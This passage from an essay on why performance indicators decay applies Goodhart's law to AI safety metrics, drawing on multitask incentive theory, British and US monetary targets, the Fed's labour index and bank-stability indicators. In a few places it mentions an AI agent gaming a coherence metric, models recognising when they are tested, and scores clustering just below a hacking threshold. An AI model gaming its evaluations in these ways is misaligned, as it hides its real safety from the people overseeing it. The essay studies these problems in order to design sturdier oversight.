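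Gaming produces a gap between scores on the official test and scores on a new test of the same ability. Selection on noise also produces a gap, but one caused by gaming should appear or widen after decisions start to depend on the score. Gaming may also cause results to cluster just on the safe side of a threshold, such as repeated hacking scores of 48% and 49% when 50% would delay a release. If a safety score improves for a year while incidents in use do not fall, the score may have improved without a real gain in safety.

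#### Rewarding one of several tasks

Rewarding people on a measure can do harm even if the measure is accurate and everyone is honest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows this for an employee who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The paper opens with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that the tests measure.

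If the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best reward for the measured task is, in simplified form,

best reward = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *s*.

Here *B*₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one, and *s* is the number of unmeasured hours the employee gives up for each extra measured hour. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour spent blocking known attacks is worth 3 and an hour spent looking for new kinds of attack is worth 5. If *s* is 0.4, the best reward is 3 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, much less than the work is worth. If *s* is 0.8, the result is 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1, and the company would do better with no reward. Noise in the measurement would make the best positive reward even smaller.

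Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a case in which the job is worthless without the unmeasured work and the worker can shift effort freely between tasks. Any reward for the measured task then draws all the effort to it, and the job becomes worthless. With a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to favour either task and will divide the time as instructed. The fixed wage is therefore best, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

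The argument assumes that people will do some unmeasured work without being rewarded for it, because they enjoy it up to a point. If a developer's staff would look for new attacks only if paid by results, a fixed wage would not protect that work. The assumption seems reasonable for researchers who chose to work on safety, but less so for a product team with a launch date. A good score that lets a team release its model is also a reward, even if nobody's pay depends on it.

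Splitting the jobs can help. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer should give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and give another worker the rest. A developer could similarly set a target for the team that maintains its filter but not for the team that searches for unknown attacks.

The harm is hard to see in an indicator set because it affects work that nobody measures. Campbell advises collecting the judgements of staff and of the people a programme serves. If those judgements contradict the numbers, he would treat the numbers as suspect until someone has explained the difference.

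### Loss of variation

Measures can also lose their meaning through success. In 1994, Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta used the term "performance paradox" for the idea that organisations keep control by not knowing exactly what performance is. They observed that performance measures multiply quickly and that new ones tend to correlate only weakly with old ones.

Meyer (2003), in *The running down of performance measures*, explains that people generally improve whatever is measured, sometimes without improving the underlying performance. Either way, differences in measured performance usually shrink, so the measure becomes less able to separate good performance from bad. His cases range from batting averages in baseball to emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants. Benchmark saturation is the same process in AI.

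If every developer improves until their models are similarly safe, but the indicator stays as noisy as before, a ranking of the models would mostly reflect luck. Suppose the variance of true safety falls from 1 to 0.1 while the variance of the noise stays at 1. A model that scores one point above average was previously half a point safer than average in expectation, but now it is only 0.09 points safer.

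As an indicator loses its meaning, the spread of scores narrows, the average approaches the maximum, and the ranking of models changes almost at random from one reading to the next. These signs don't show whether the models have really improved. To find out, the developer needs a fresh test, on which models that have really improved will keep most of their gains.

An indicator can still be useful after its scores stop varying. If every version of a filter stops 99.9% of a fixed set of known attacks, developers can't use the test to pick the best version, but a drop in the score can still show that an update has broken something. A developer might keep the test to catch such failures while looking for a harder one to measure progress.

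An indicator that has lost its meaning is hard to replace, because a new one that agreed perfectly with it would have the same problem, and one that barely agrees with it may measure something else. In *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, Meyer (2002) judges a business measure by whether it has predicted later performance. A developer could similarly check whether bad readings on a safety indicator came before quarters with more incidents, but it can't do this for catastrophes that have never happened.

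### Measurability drift

Drift differs from the other mechanisms in that it changes which numbers the organisation collects rather than what a number means. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, observes that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important. One of his examples is the h-index, a citation-based measure of a scientist's influence, which its inventor recommended as easy to compute from an existing database. In a standing set, the preference for easy measures can operate again at every review. An indicator that takes six weeks of expert work arrives late, costs too much and provokes arguments, so there is always a sensible reason to replace it.

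Another illustration with invented figures shows how quickly this can add up. A set has ten indicators, five of them hard to collect. At each review, every remaining hard indicator has a probability of 0.2 of being dropped, and every replacement is easy. The expected number of hard indicators after *n* reviews is

5 × 0.8ⁿ,

which comes to about 1.6 after five reviews. There is also a 14% chance that none remain. The set still has ten indicators, and nobody gamed anything.

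The result depends on the assumption that reviews never add a hard indicator. A set with five hard indicators loses one per review on average, so if each review also added one on average, the expected number would stay at five.

Drift shows in the history of the list, as a falling share of indicators that need expert judgement or a falling cost of collecting the whole set. It may not be visible in any single indicator's data, since the remaining indicators can all be accurate and valid. Another sign is a growing number of incidents of a kind that no current indicator covers. Several removals in the same direction are much better evidence of drift than a single removal, such as that of persuasion from OpenAI's list, which proves little.

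### Testing the remedies

People who design indicators usually recommend some combination of five remedies. None of them works against all four mechanisms.

| Remedy | Selection on noise | Gaming | Loss of variation | Measurability drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several indicators | Helps if their errors are independent | Helps partly; unmeasured work still suffers | Helps only while some still separate models | Fails: the added ones may all be easy |
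| Hidden tests | Fails if the developer selects on the hidden score | Helps until the content leaks | Fails: a hidden test can be too easy | Fails |
| Rotating tests | Helps: a new test exposes earlier luck | Helps against memorised answers | Helps only if the new tests are harder | Can make it worse |
| Outside audit | Helps if auditors retest | Helps | Fails if auditors only confirm the scores | Helps only if auditors review the list |
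| No direct reward | Fails: luck needs no motive | Helps most | Slows it at best | Fails: convenience is motive enough |

Using several indicators helps most when the problem is noise. If a developer averages four tests like the one in the first illustration, with independent errors, a version with an average score of 3 has an expected true safety of 2.4, compared with 1.5 for a version that scores 3 on a single test. But if all four tests use the same AI model as a judge, they may share its errors, in which case averaging will help much less. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which covers the testing of search systems, predicts that systems tuned to one AI judge will do worse on other measures, and recommends using several complementary metrics together with human judgements.

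The evidence that using several indicators reduces gaming is less encouraging. Campbell assumed that several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, but noted that V. F. Ridgway had doubted this in 1956. According to Martin's summary of Ridgway's essay, single, multiple and composite measures had all had undesirable consequences for organisations. To keep their agent from gaming coherence, the engineers in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* limited the number of levels in the groupings and added a measure of usability. The agent then failed to meet all three criteria at once in any of 15 runs, which the paper attributes to a real conflict between them. The additional indicator was useful because it exposed the conflict, but it couldn't show which criterion to relax.

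Manheim suggests reducing manipulation by keeping metrics secret, choosing them at random, or choosing them after the event. He acknowledges that this makes the process less fair and transparent, since people can't easily challenge a standard they haven't seen. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. Hidden tests are also noisy, so if a developer compares 50 versions of a model on one and keeps the best, the winning score is inflated just as it would be on a public test. The chosen version then needs a further test that played no part in the choice.

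Rotating test questions is the clearest example of a remedy for one way indicators lose their meaning that worsens another. Replacing the questions makes memorised answers useless, but it is also a chance to substitute a cheaper test, and frequent changes make results harder to compare over time. A developer could change the questions while keeping their subject and difficulty fixed, so that each rotation doesn't reopen the choice of what to measure.

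Campbell's cases give some support for outside audits. An outside evaluator discovered the cheating in Texarkana, and a teachers' union acted as watchdog over a later scheme in Seattle. But an auditor who only checks whether the developer calculated its ten indicators correctly would miss drift, so the audit also has to cover the indicators the developer dropped and its reasons for dropping them. A rule that a hard indicator may be replaced only by another hard one would address drift more directly, provided someone other than the owner decides what counts as hard.

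The remedy that follows most directly from Holmstrom and Milgrom is to remove the reward, but a safety threshold doesn't work without consequences. A developer can keep the consequence for the model, such as a delayed release, without tying the pay of the staff who run the test to its result. Some pressure will remain if those staff, or their managers, want the release to go ahead.

### How fast and how far

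Theory does not establish how quickly an indicator decays or how much damage results. Manheim and Garrabrant expect stronger effects where more effort goes into optimising the proxy, but a developer can't work out from this how many training runs or bonus rounds a test will remain useful for. Meyer recommends examining measures continuously and replenishing them as they deteriorate, but leaves the manager to decide how often to replenish them.

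The size of an indicator's loss of meaning is harder to establish than its speed. Correcting a score for noise requires knowing the variance of true safety, which nobody observes directly. Repeated tests can reveal how much a score varies by chance, but not an error that every test shares. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's distinction between useless and harmful optimisation depends on the most extreme errors, and a developer will have seen very few of those. To apply the multitask formula, an employer would have to know how much work each reward displaces, even though that work isn't measured.

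Of these mechanisms, drift is the one whose speed a developer can most easily estimate, using the minutes of its own reviews. If each hard-to-collect indicator has a 0.2 probability of being dropped at each review, about half are gone after three reviews, or nine months on a quarterly schedule. If the probability is 0.05, losing half takes more than three years. To estimate the rate, someone has to mark the hard-to-collect indicators when the set begins, before there is any reason to drop them.

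## How central banks adopted and dropped measures of money and the labour market

Goodhart's law came out of central banks' attempts to hold down inflation by controlling the money supply. Governments and central banks publicly announced their targets and, later, their reasons for dropping them, so outsiders can trace how the measures of money failed and what these institutions did about it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, left a similar record for a labour market index, which failed even though nobody had set a target for it.

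### Targets for money

A *monetary aggregate* is a total of the money that people and companies hold. Narrow aggregates include little more than cash, and broad ones add savings deposits. Their names run from M0 to M4, and the same name can mean different things in different countries. An aggregate is a useful guide to spending only if its *velocity*, the ratio of a year's national income to the stock of money, is predictable. If a government wants spending to grow by 6% a year and expects velocity to rise by 2%, it will aim for money growth of about 4%. If velocity falls by 4% instead, spending will not grow even though the government hits its target.

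Countries that adopted monetary targets in the mid-1970s had recently experienced high inflation and rapid growth in money. According to a Reserve Bank of Australia paper by Argy, Brennan and Stevens, it became widely accepted that inflation would not fall unless money grew more slowly. *British monetary targets 1976 to 1987* recounts that Britain's Labour government introduced published targets in 1976, first for M3 and then for £M3. £M3 was a broad aggregate consisting mainly of sterling deposits in British banks. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government put it at the centre of a medium-term strategy, with target ranges that declined over four years.

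The government soon made exceptions. Later in 1980 it cut interest rates to help companies, although £M3 was growing faster than its target range allowed, according to a *Chronology of events*. Fforde's *Setting monetary objectives* explains that the government set one range for three aggregates for 1982/83. In October 1985 the Chancellor declined to force £M3 back into its range, because other indicators suggested that policy did not need to be tighter.

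A year later the governor of the Bank of England reviewed the results in a lecture, *Financial change and broad money*. Britain had met only two of its last six annual targets for £M3, one of them after raising the range. Velocity had risen fairly consistently from the end of the war until 1979, but the velocity of broad money had fallen by an average of 4% a year since 1980. Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, gives the velocity of M3 as 3.67 in 1980 and 2.64 in 1986. Over the same years inflation fell from a peak of more than 20% to about 3%. Anyone who relied on £M3 alone would have expected much higher inflation.

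The government dropped the explicit target for broad money in its Budget of 17 March 1987. According to Hansard (1987), it kept a range of 2% to 6% for M0, the narrowest aggregate, and promised to continue taking broad money into account. Before the Budget, £M3, a measure of broad money, was meant to trigger action; afterwards it only informed judgement.

The Bank of England stopped publishing M3 in July 1989 for a different reason. Abbey National, a building society (a mutual mortgage lender), had become a bank. M3 included deposits in banks but not in building societies, so the conversion would have raised M3 even if no one had saved more. The Bank's *Definitions of the monetary aggregates* (1990) reports that the conversion prompted a wider review of the definitions. The definition of M4, which covers both kinds of institution, did not change.

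#### The United States

The Federal Reserve switched from one measure of money to another before it gave up on such measures. Thomas Hoenig, who headed the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, recalled that the link between M1 and inflation began to break down in the mid-1970s. The Federal Reserve redefined M1 several times to try to repair the link, then shifted its emphasis to the broader M2 in 1987. M2's link with inflation lasted only a few more years.

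Greenspan (1993), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress on 20 July that M2 had been "downgraded as a reliable indicator of financial conditions in the economy". If M2 had still tracked the economy as it used to, its weakness would have meant a severe contraction, but policymakers expected growth of about 2.5% that year. Greenspan attributed much of the discrepancy to changes in finance: savings institutions were shrinking, banks had pulled back after heavy loan losses, and savers were moving their deposits into bond and stock funds, which M2 did not include. The law still required the Federal Reserve to set ranges for money growth, and it lowered the range for M2 by one percentage point, to between 1% and 5%. Greenspan stressed that this was a technical correction and did not mean tighter policy.

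He offered no single replacement. The Federal Reserve would look at many kinds of data, though he admitted that some of them would always seem to weigh against a step that later turned out to have been necessary. He also recommended paying attention to real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. These can't be observed directly, so the Federal Reserve was replacing an indicator it could count with one it had to estimate, the opposite of measurability drift. The Los Angeles Times' *The Fed Gets Real on Money Supply* (1993) reported that many observers found the Federal Reserve's policy puzzling.

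The Federal Reserve published M3, a broader US aggregate, until 23 March 2006. Its *Discontinuance of M3* (2005) announced the decision four months ahead. The Board of Governors had concluded that M3 added no information about the economy beyond what M2 provided, that it had played no role in policy for many years, and that collecting the data cost more than it was worth. The Board still used M2 as the standard of comparison, although M2 had itself been downgraded twelve years earlier.

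The Board also stopped publishing some of M3's components, including repurchase agreements (a form of short-term borrowing) and Eurodollars (dollar deposits held abroad), which made the decision harder to reverse. If an organisation drops a composite index but keeps publishing the inputs, others can still calculate it. Otherwise, the series will have a gap if the organisation later revives the index.

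### Did control break the relationship?

Monetary targets may have failed because targeting the money supply broke its relationship with inflation, as Goodhart's law predicts. Another explanation is that deregulation and new financial products would have broken that relationship even without a target.

The timing in Britain fits deregulation better than targeting as the explanation for the fall in velocity. Velocity kept rising for four years after the first targets, from 3.26 in 1976 to 3.67 in 1980. It began to fall only after the government abolished exchange controls (limits on moving money abroad) in 1979 and the "corset", a restraint on the growth of banks' deposits, in 1980. Velocity had also fallen once before, from 3.23 in 1970 to 2.56 in 1974, when there was no published target.

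The governor's comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. Germany and Switzerland also had targets, but did better with them than Britain and the United States, where finance was changing faster. Canada and Australia had given up their targets. The comparison covers only a few countries, and the governor thought the relationship might be starting to shift in Germany too. Greenspan said the Federal Reserve had never held single-mindedly to a narrow path for M2, yet M2 failed anyway.

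Attempts to control money probably still contributed to the fall in velocity. The governor listed high real interest rates among the causes, and interest rates were the main instrument for controlling money. When deposits pay well, people and companies have a reason to hold more of them. Banks were also competing harder for savings. Accounts that paid no interest or required seven days' notice fell from 71% of the London clearing banks' deposits in 1980 to 41% in 1985. Part of that competition came from the removal of controls, so the two explanations overlap. Both also came from a central bank, which has an interest in blaming changes outside its control when it has missed its targets.

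Deregulation explains the timing better than control does, but the records do not show how much each contributed to the fall in velocity. This matters to an indicator's owner because removing the consequences attached to the number may restore its meaning if control is the problem, but the number will stay unreliable if the world has changed.

### The Labor Market Conditions Index

The Federal Reserve staff's Labor Market Conditions Index (LMCI) is a cleaner case, because policymakers never set a target for it. *Assessing the Change in Labor Market Conditions* (Chung, Fallick and colleagues, 2014), written by the economists who built the index, describes the problem it was meant to solve. In December 2013 the unemployment rate fell by 0.3 percentage points, a strong improvement, but employers added only 74,000 jobs, a weak gain. The LMCI combined 19 monthly indicators into one number so that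 analysts would not have to weigh such conflicts by eye. The indicators covered unemployment, employment, working hours, wages, vacancies, hiring, layoffs, resignations, and surveys of consumers and businesses.

#### One number from 19 series

The economists first estimated a slow-moving trend for each indicator and subtracted it. They then used a *dynamic factor model*, which assumes that a few hidden forces drive most of what the indicators have in common. With a single hidden force, the model would be

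*y*ᵢₜ = *h*ᵢ × *f*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ.

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the distance of indicator *i* from its trend in month *t*, *f*ₜ is the hidden state of the labour market, *h*ᵢ is how strongly the indicator responds to it, and *e*ᵢₜ is the variation specific to that indicator. The actual model has three hidden forces, each depending on the values of all three in the previous two months. A computer finds the coefficients that make the observed data most likely and uses them to estimate the hidden forces. The LMCI is the combination of the three that accounts for most of the indicators' shared movement. It captured about two-thirds of the total variation in the 19 indicators.

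Such a model gives most weight to indicators that agree with each other. As an invented example, suppose *f* and two indicators all have a variance of 1, and *h* is 0.9 for job advertisements and 0.3 for wage growth. If the peculiar parts are independent and the model ignores earlier months, each indicator's weight is proportional to *h* / (1 − *h*²). This gives 0.9 / 0.19 = 4.7 for advertisements and 0.3 / 0.91 = 0.33 for wage growth, so advertisements count about 14 times as much.

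This is sensible if an indicator diverges from the others because of noise, but it may also diverge because it is the only one that has detected something new. A safety index built this way would give little weight to a measure of a new kind of attack if the attack left the developer's other indicators unchanged.

The economists left out four alternative measures of unemployment because near-duplicates would have pulled the index towards the unemployment rate. They also left out the government's direct survey of job vacancies because it began only in December 2000 and arrived late each month, which made the results unstable. They used an index of job advertisements with a much longer history instead. They had a good statistical reason for choosing this more convenient series, but it later caused trouble.

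#### Why the staff stopped

The staff began publishing the index monthly on 6 October 2014, as *Updating the Labor Market Conditions Index* (Chung, Nekarda and Ratner, 2014) had announced, and stopped on 3 August 2017. In their notice, preserved in FRED's *Federal Reserve Board of Governors Labor Market Conditions Index*, they wrote that the index no longer summarised changes in the labour market well, and gave reasons relating to detrending, measurement and wages.

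Detrending affected the estimates more than the staff expected. To separate trend from cycle, they used about eight years of data on either side of each month, so for the latest month they had to simulate the next eight years. The deep recession of 2008–2009 also distorted the trends. By the end of 2013 the unemployment rate was below its estimated trend, which Chung and colleagues believed the recession had raised. The level of the index peaked in 2007, but they found it implausible that the labour market was tighter then than in 2000. They therefore advised readers to look only at short-run changes in the index, reasoning that the trends moved slowly.

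But changes also depend on the trend. As an invented example, suppose unemployment falls by 0.2 points over a few months while the trend falls by 0.05 points. The cyclical improvement is then 0.15 points. If a revised estimate puts the fall in the trend at 0.15 points, the improvement shrinks to 0.05 points, a third of the original figure, although nobody has revised the unemployment rate itself.

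The staff also said that changes in the measurement of some indicators had "significantly degraded their signal content". They didn't say which indicators, but the index of job advertisements is the best documented candidate. Cajner and Ratner (2016) found in *A Cautionary Note on the Help Wanted Online Data* that the index rose by only 4% between the end of 2012 and the end of 2015, while the government's count of job openings rose by 48%. Part of the explanation was that Craigslist, a large advertising website, had started charging $25 for job advertisements in one city after another. They compared cities where the price had risen with cities where it had not, and estimated that the increases had reduced the total number of online job advertisements by 12% by the end of 2015. This explained about a quarter of the gap between the two measures, and the rest remained unexplained. The problem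 was significant because the index was, by one measure, the fifth most influential of the 19 indicators.

Finally, including average hourly earnings had not produced a meaningful link between the index and wage growth. Most theories predict that wages rise faster when workers are scarce, but in the original 2014 estimates an unexpected rise in wage growth slightly lowered the index. Earnings ranked 17th of the 19 indicators in influence. The model was designed to find movement that the indicators shared, and wages shared little with the rest. Including an important variable in a composite doesn't ensure that the composite will be informative about it.

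These problems all fall outside gaming, selection on noise and loss of variation. The advertisement index lost meaning because a website changed its prices for commercial reasons. A developer's count of blocked accounts could go wrong in the same way if a payment company changed its identity checks. The owner of an indicator therefore has to watch the source of the data as well as the people with a motive to influence it.

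This particular model failed, which does not necessarily mean that labour-market indices fail in general. The Kansas City Fed (2017) was still publishing its own index, based on 24 variables, in September 2017. The Board's staff also do not appear to have been hiding bad news, since FRED's *Change in Labor Market Conditions Index* (2017) shows a gain in each of its last five months.

### How a series survives a change of definition

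Ending a series is sometimes the right choice, but often the owner wants to improve the definition and keep the history. The usual method is to *splice* the old and new versions, which requires measuring both for at least one period.

Suppose an old index is 120 in the overlap month and a new one is 80. The owner then multiplies every later value of the new index by 120 / 80 = 1.5.

| Month | Old index | New index | Spliced series |
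|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 120 | 80 | 120 |
| One month later | Ended | 84 | 84 × 1.5 = 126 |
| Two months later | Ended | 90 | 90 × 1.5 = 135 |

The spliced series keeps the new index's growth rates. A rise from 80 to 84 is 5%, and so is a rise from 120 to 126.

The calculation assumes that the old index would have stayed 1.5 times as high as the new one, which can't be tested with one month of overlap. If the ratio in successive months is 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3, the two versions are measuring different things, and no single multiplier will join them. Noise in the overlap month also distorts every later value. If the new index had been 75 that month, the multiplier would have been 1.6 and those values would be about 7% higher. A longer overlap lets the owner average out the noise and see whether the ratio drifts.

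Multiplication works for an index with no upper limit, but it can push a percentage score above 100%. If a model scores 96% on an old hacking test and 30% on a harder one, the multiplier is 3.2, and a later score of 40% on the new test would become 128%. Adding the 66-point difference instead would give 106%. Percentage scores near their limit need a method that accounts for the difficulty of the tasks.

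If a series is not spliced when its definition changes, it can show growth that never happened. In the quarterly figures in Hansard's *Money growth* (1991), Britain's M3 grew by 16.9% in the year to the third quarter of 1981 and by 25.0% in the year to the fourth. The annual rate stayed at about 20% or more for four quarters and then dropped to 8.9%. M4 grew by between 11.9% and 14.0% throughout. A one-off jump in the level of a series raises its annual growth rate for four quarters, so the most likely cause is a change in what M3 included. The Bank of England's series had enough of these breaks to justify a technical paper, Topping and Bishop's *Breaks in monetary series* (1989).

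A list of definition changes helps readers find breaks in a series. In July 1986, a minister told Parliament how the definitions of seven monetary aggregates had changed since June 1979 (Hansard, 1986). For example, the Treasury's M0 changed in 1984 from end-of-month levels to averages of Wednesday levels.

Revisions need a record too, because a number can change after people have acted on it. Siegel noted in *Fed Labor Conditions Index Drops to Neg 0.7 in August* that the Federal Reserve staff had revised the LMCI's July change from 1.0 to 1.3 by the following month. *Federal Reserve Board of Governors Labor Market Conditions Index*, in the ALFRED archive of superseded data, contains the versions published from October 2014 to July 2017. Readers can use these to see which figures policymakers had on a given day, which the final series doesn't show. If a developer overwrites last quarter's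 score with a corrected one, it loses the evidence of whether its committee acted reasonably at the time.

A composite index can also continue after one of its components is dropped. The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes a Leading Economic Index meant to signal turning points in the US economy. In 2012, more than 18 years after Greenspan's testimony, it replaced inflation-adjusted M2 with an index of credit conditions. It applied the change back to 1990 and kept M2 for earlier years, so the index kept its long history, but with different components before and after that date. A weak component can remain in a composite for a long time because the other components keep the total plausible.

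### How the failures came to light

In each of these cases, evidence from outside the indicator revealed the problem. British money growth was too fast for the inflation that followed, and American money growth was too slow for an expanding economy. Job advertisements hardly rose while a separate survey showed many more vacancies. The survey comparison is the easiest for a developer to copy, because the developer doesn't have to wait for harm to occur. If two measures of the same thing come from sources with different weaknesses, a disagreement between them can show that one has gone wrong.

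Policymakers did not always act quickly after noticing a problem with a measure. The velocity of money in Britain changed direction in 1980, but the government kept its monetary target until 1987, redefining it and revising its range several times. Each change had a plausible justification, but the governor eventually concluded that repeated adjustments could undermine confidence in the policy the target was meant to support. The LMCI lasted less than three years, perhaps because it was a staff research product and no government had staked its reputation on it.

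It is much harder to establish whether dropping an indicator was the right decision. According to Hansard (1991), £M3 grew by 20.9% in 1987–88, the first financial year without a target and the fastest growth in a table that starts in 1979. The target may have been holding money growth back after all, or the changes in finance may have continued. We can't tell which, because we can't observe how £M3 would have grown if the government had kept the target.

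## How financial-stability authorities choose and maintain indicator sets

The work of financial-stability authorities is the closest institutional parallel to monitoring catastrophic risk from AI, because they have to choose indicators of something severe and rare, with few precedents to learn from. Britain had a crisis among smaller banks in 1973–75, another in 1990–94, and then the global financial crisis that began in 2007. Crises are too infrequent for authorities to check their indicators regularly. Inflation figures, by contrast, appear every month, so a central bank soon finds out when a measure of money has stopped predicting them.

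### The Bank of England's core indicators

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the British financial system as a whole. Every quarter it sets the rate of the *countercyclical capital buffer*. Capital is money from a bank's owners that absorbs losses, and the buffer is extra capital that banks build up when risks are growing and can use when losses occur. The rate is a percentage of *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which safer loans count for less. At a rate of 2%, a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted British assets needs a £2 billion buffer.

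The Bank of England named 18 core indicators for this decision in *The Financial Policy Committee's powers to supplement capital requirements* (2014).

| Group | Indicators in 2014 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' balance sheets | 9 | Capital relative to assets, short-term borrowing, large and fast-growing exposures abroad |
| Balance sheets of borrowers and the country | 5 | Credit relative to GDP, credit growth, external debt |
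| Market conditions | 4 | Long-term interest rates, expected share-price volatility, interest margins on new loans |

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee chose indicators that had, with hindsight, helped to identify earlier periods of instability and that matched its view of when it would need to act. It kept the list fairly short so that its decisions would be consistent and outsiders could follow them. The Bank's current policy, *The Financial Policy Committee's approach to setting the countercyclical capital buffer* (2023), adds that indicators should usually give one to three years' warning, because banks normally get 12 months to meet an increase in the buffer. A developer could work out the warning it needs in the same way. For example, if a new safeguard takes six months to build, the developer needs indicators that give at least six months' warning.

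The Bank publishes the values every quarter. Beside each one it prints the figure from a year earlier, the range since 1987 and the average for 2006, the last full year before the crisis. Readers can quickly see whether conditions resemble those of 2006.

#### Why the committee keeps its discretion

The FPC refuses to tie its decisions mechanically to any set of indicators, partly because the same movement can mean opposite things. A rise in banks' return on assets may mean they are holding riskier assets, while a fall may mean they are charging too little for risk. The committee also allowed for Goodhart's law, and the Bank of England warned from the start that using the indicators might make them less informative.

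The committee published the conditions that would make it more likely to act: larger deviations from historical values, agreement among the indicators, and agreement between the indicators and reports from supervisors and market contacts. Economists call this arrangement *guided discretion*. The authority commits to looking at certain indicators and explaining its decision, but not to making a particular decision.

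A committee can always find a reason to wait, especially in a boom, when banks are profitable and few people want tighter rules. The FPC has barely been tested on this, because Britain has had no credit boom like that of the 2000s since the committee gained its legal powers in 2013. It has shown that it can loosen requirements quickly. In March 2020 it cut the buffer to 0% so that banks could keep lending through the pandemic (Bank of England, *Financial Stability Report*, 2020).

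#### How the list has changed

By December 2020 the list had 17 indicators, according to the Bank of England's *Core indicators* (2020). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) had added a measure of whether banks hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, and had removed measures of the average risk weight on banks' assets and their reliance on short-term wholesale funding. The Bank's *FPC core indicators* (2025) contains 13. The FPC had removed the indicators for Britain's net foreign assets and current account by June 2024, and those for margins on new loans and banks' exposures abroad by June 2025.

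The Bank described the 2020 revisions as improvements, but gave no reasons in its 2025 table for the later removals. Some of the reasons are easy to guess. The indicator of exposures abroad, for example, may belong elsewhere because the buffer applies to British lending. But that indicator would have raised concerns about the United States, Ireland and Spain at the end of 2006, so the Bank should have explained why it was removed. The removals don't look much like measurability drift, since the current account, one of the indicators removed, is a routine official statistic.

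The Bank documents smaller changes better. In its notes to the 2025 table, it records that the source for one ratio changed in September 2024 and that it restated the values back to the end of 2020. The remaining indicators also kept their old numbers, so the list jumps from 2 to 4 and a reader can see that one is missing.

### The IMF's Financial Soundness Indicators

The FPC can revise its list at any time because only one country uses it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) maintains a list for many countries, which have to calculate each figure in the same way. The IMF began the project in the late 1990s, according to the Joint Vienna Institute's *The New Financial Soundness Indicators (FSI)*.

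The IMF's 2006 guide, *Financial Soundness Indicators*, divided its indicators into a core set and an "encouraged" set that countries could add, based on a survey that scored each candidate for usefulness. The highest-scoring indicators became the core set, and those with average scores between 3.0 and 3.4 formed the basis of the encouraged set. The 12 core indicators all covered banks and other deposit-takers. Of the 27 encouraged indicators, 13 covered deposit-takers and the rest covered other financial companies, businesses, households and markets.

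A survey of this kind records what people find useful, which may differ from what precedes a crisis. The IMF put household debt and property prices in the encouraged set, so a country could have compiled the whole core set in 2006 without collecting either. But the Bank of England found that household debt had risen sharply relative to income before a wide range of crises, and that property prices often peaked one or two years before a crisis.

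#### The 2019 revision

After the global financial crisis exposed gaps in the data, the G20 group of large economies called for a new list of indicators (IMF, 2022). The IMF's *Financial Soundness Indicators Compilation Guide 2019* (2019) recommends 50 indicators, 13 of them new. The original list had 39, so at most 37 of those remain as separate indicators.

The core set for deposit-takers grew from 12 indicators to 17. The full list, in the Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan)'s *IMF Financial Soundness Indicators (2019)*, includes a stricter capital ratio and two liquidity ratios from Basel III, the international banking standards agreed after the crisis. It also includes capital as a share of total assets, which was optional in 2006. Other changes followed new accounting rules, according to the IMF's *New FSIs Guide* (2022). Outside banking, most of the expansion covered insurers,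 money market funds, pension funds, businesses and households.

The IMF also added measures of concentration and distribution, because a national average can hide a weak bank. For example, if nine of ten equally large banks had capital ratios of 13% and the other had 3%, the average would be a comfortable 12%.

The revision came 13 years after the first guide and 11 years after the worst of the crisis, and the IMF was still training national statisticians in the new definitions in 2022. Some of this delay comes from sharing one list among many countries. A common set of indicators for AI developers would face similar delays, and its tests would go out of date much faster than bank ratios do.

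### What the indicators showed before 2008

Navajas and Thegeya tested the IMF's indicators in a 2013 working paper, *Financial Soundness Indicators and Banking Crises*, using data from 2005 to 2012. They found that some indicators were correlated with banking crises and that some gave advance warning. But most of the crises in those years had a common origin, so the data provide far fewer independent tests than there are countries.

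The Bank of England checked its own list of indicators against the same crisis. Most pointed to rising threats beforehand, and several differed sharply from their historical values by 2006, but the signs in 2004 and 2005 were less clear. Some indicators gave no warning. In 2006, insuring against a large British bank's default cost an average of 0.08% of the insured debt a year, below the average of 0.12% for the years to 2006, so investors thought the banks were unusually safe just before the crisis. The Bank acknowledged that it had chosen the list knowing what had happened, which made the test easier to pass.

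Capital ratios also failed to warn of the crisis, and the reason matters for AI. The ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets is a core indicator for both the Bank and the IMF. It depends on two other quantities:

capital / risk-weighted assets = (capital / total assets) ÷ (risk-weighted assets / total assets).

For the major British banks, shareholders' capital fell from an average of 4.7% of total assets to 4.1% in 2006, while the average risk weight fell from 53.6% to 46.4%. Dividing capital by risk weight gives a ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets of 8.8% in both cases. The averages cover slightly different years, and the official ratio uses a narrower definition of capital, but it also barely moved. Banks had less capital behind each pound of assets, but the ratio stayed level because the assets were supposedly less risky.

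The simpler ratio of capital to total assets better predicted which banks would get into trouble. A safety indicator can fail in the same way if its denominator depends on a judgement about risk. For example, a developer could report every quarter that people review 97% of its agents' high-risk actions, while classifying fewer and fewer actions as high-risk. Reporting the total number of actions as well would expose the change.

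### The credit-to-GDP gap

The *credit-to-GDP gap* has a more formal role than the other indicators because Basel III includes a guide that converts it into a suggested capital buffer. The gap is household and business debt as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-term trend of that percentage. It is meant to show when borrowing has grown unusually fast relative to the economy.

The trend comes from a *Hodrick–Prescott filter*, a formula that draws a smooth line through a series. If *y*ₜ is the credit-to-GDP ratio in quarter *t* and *τ*ₜ is the trend, the filter chooses the trend that minimises

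Σ(*y*ₜ − *τ*ₜ)² + *λ* Σ[(*τ*ₜ₊₁ − *τ*ₜ) − (*τ*ₜ − *τ*ₜ₋₁)]².

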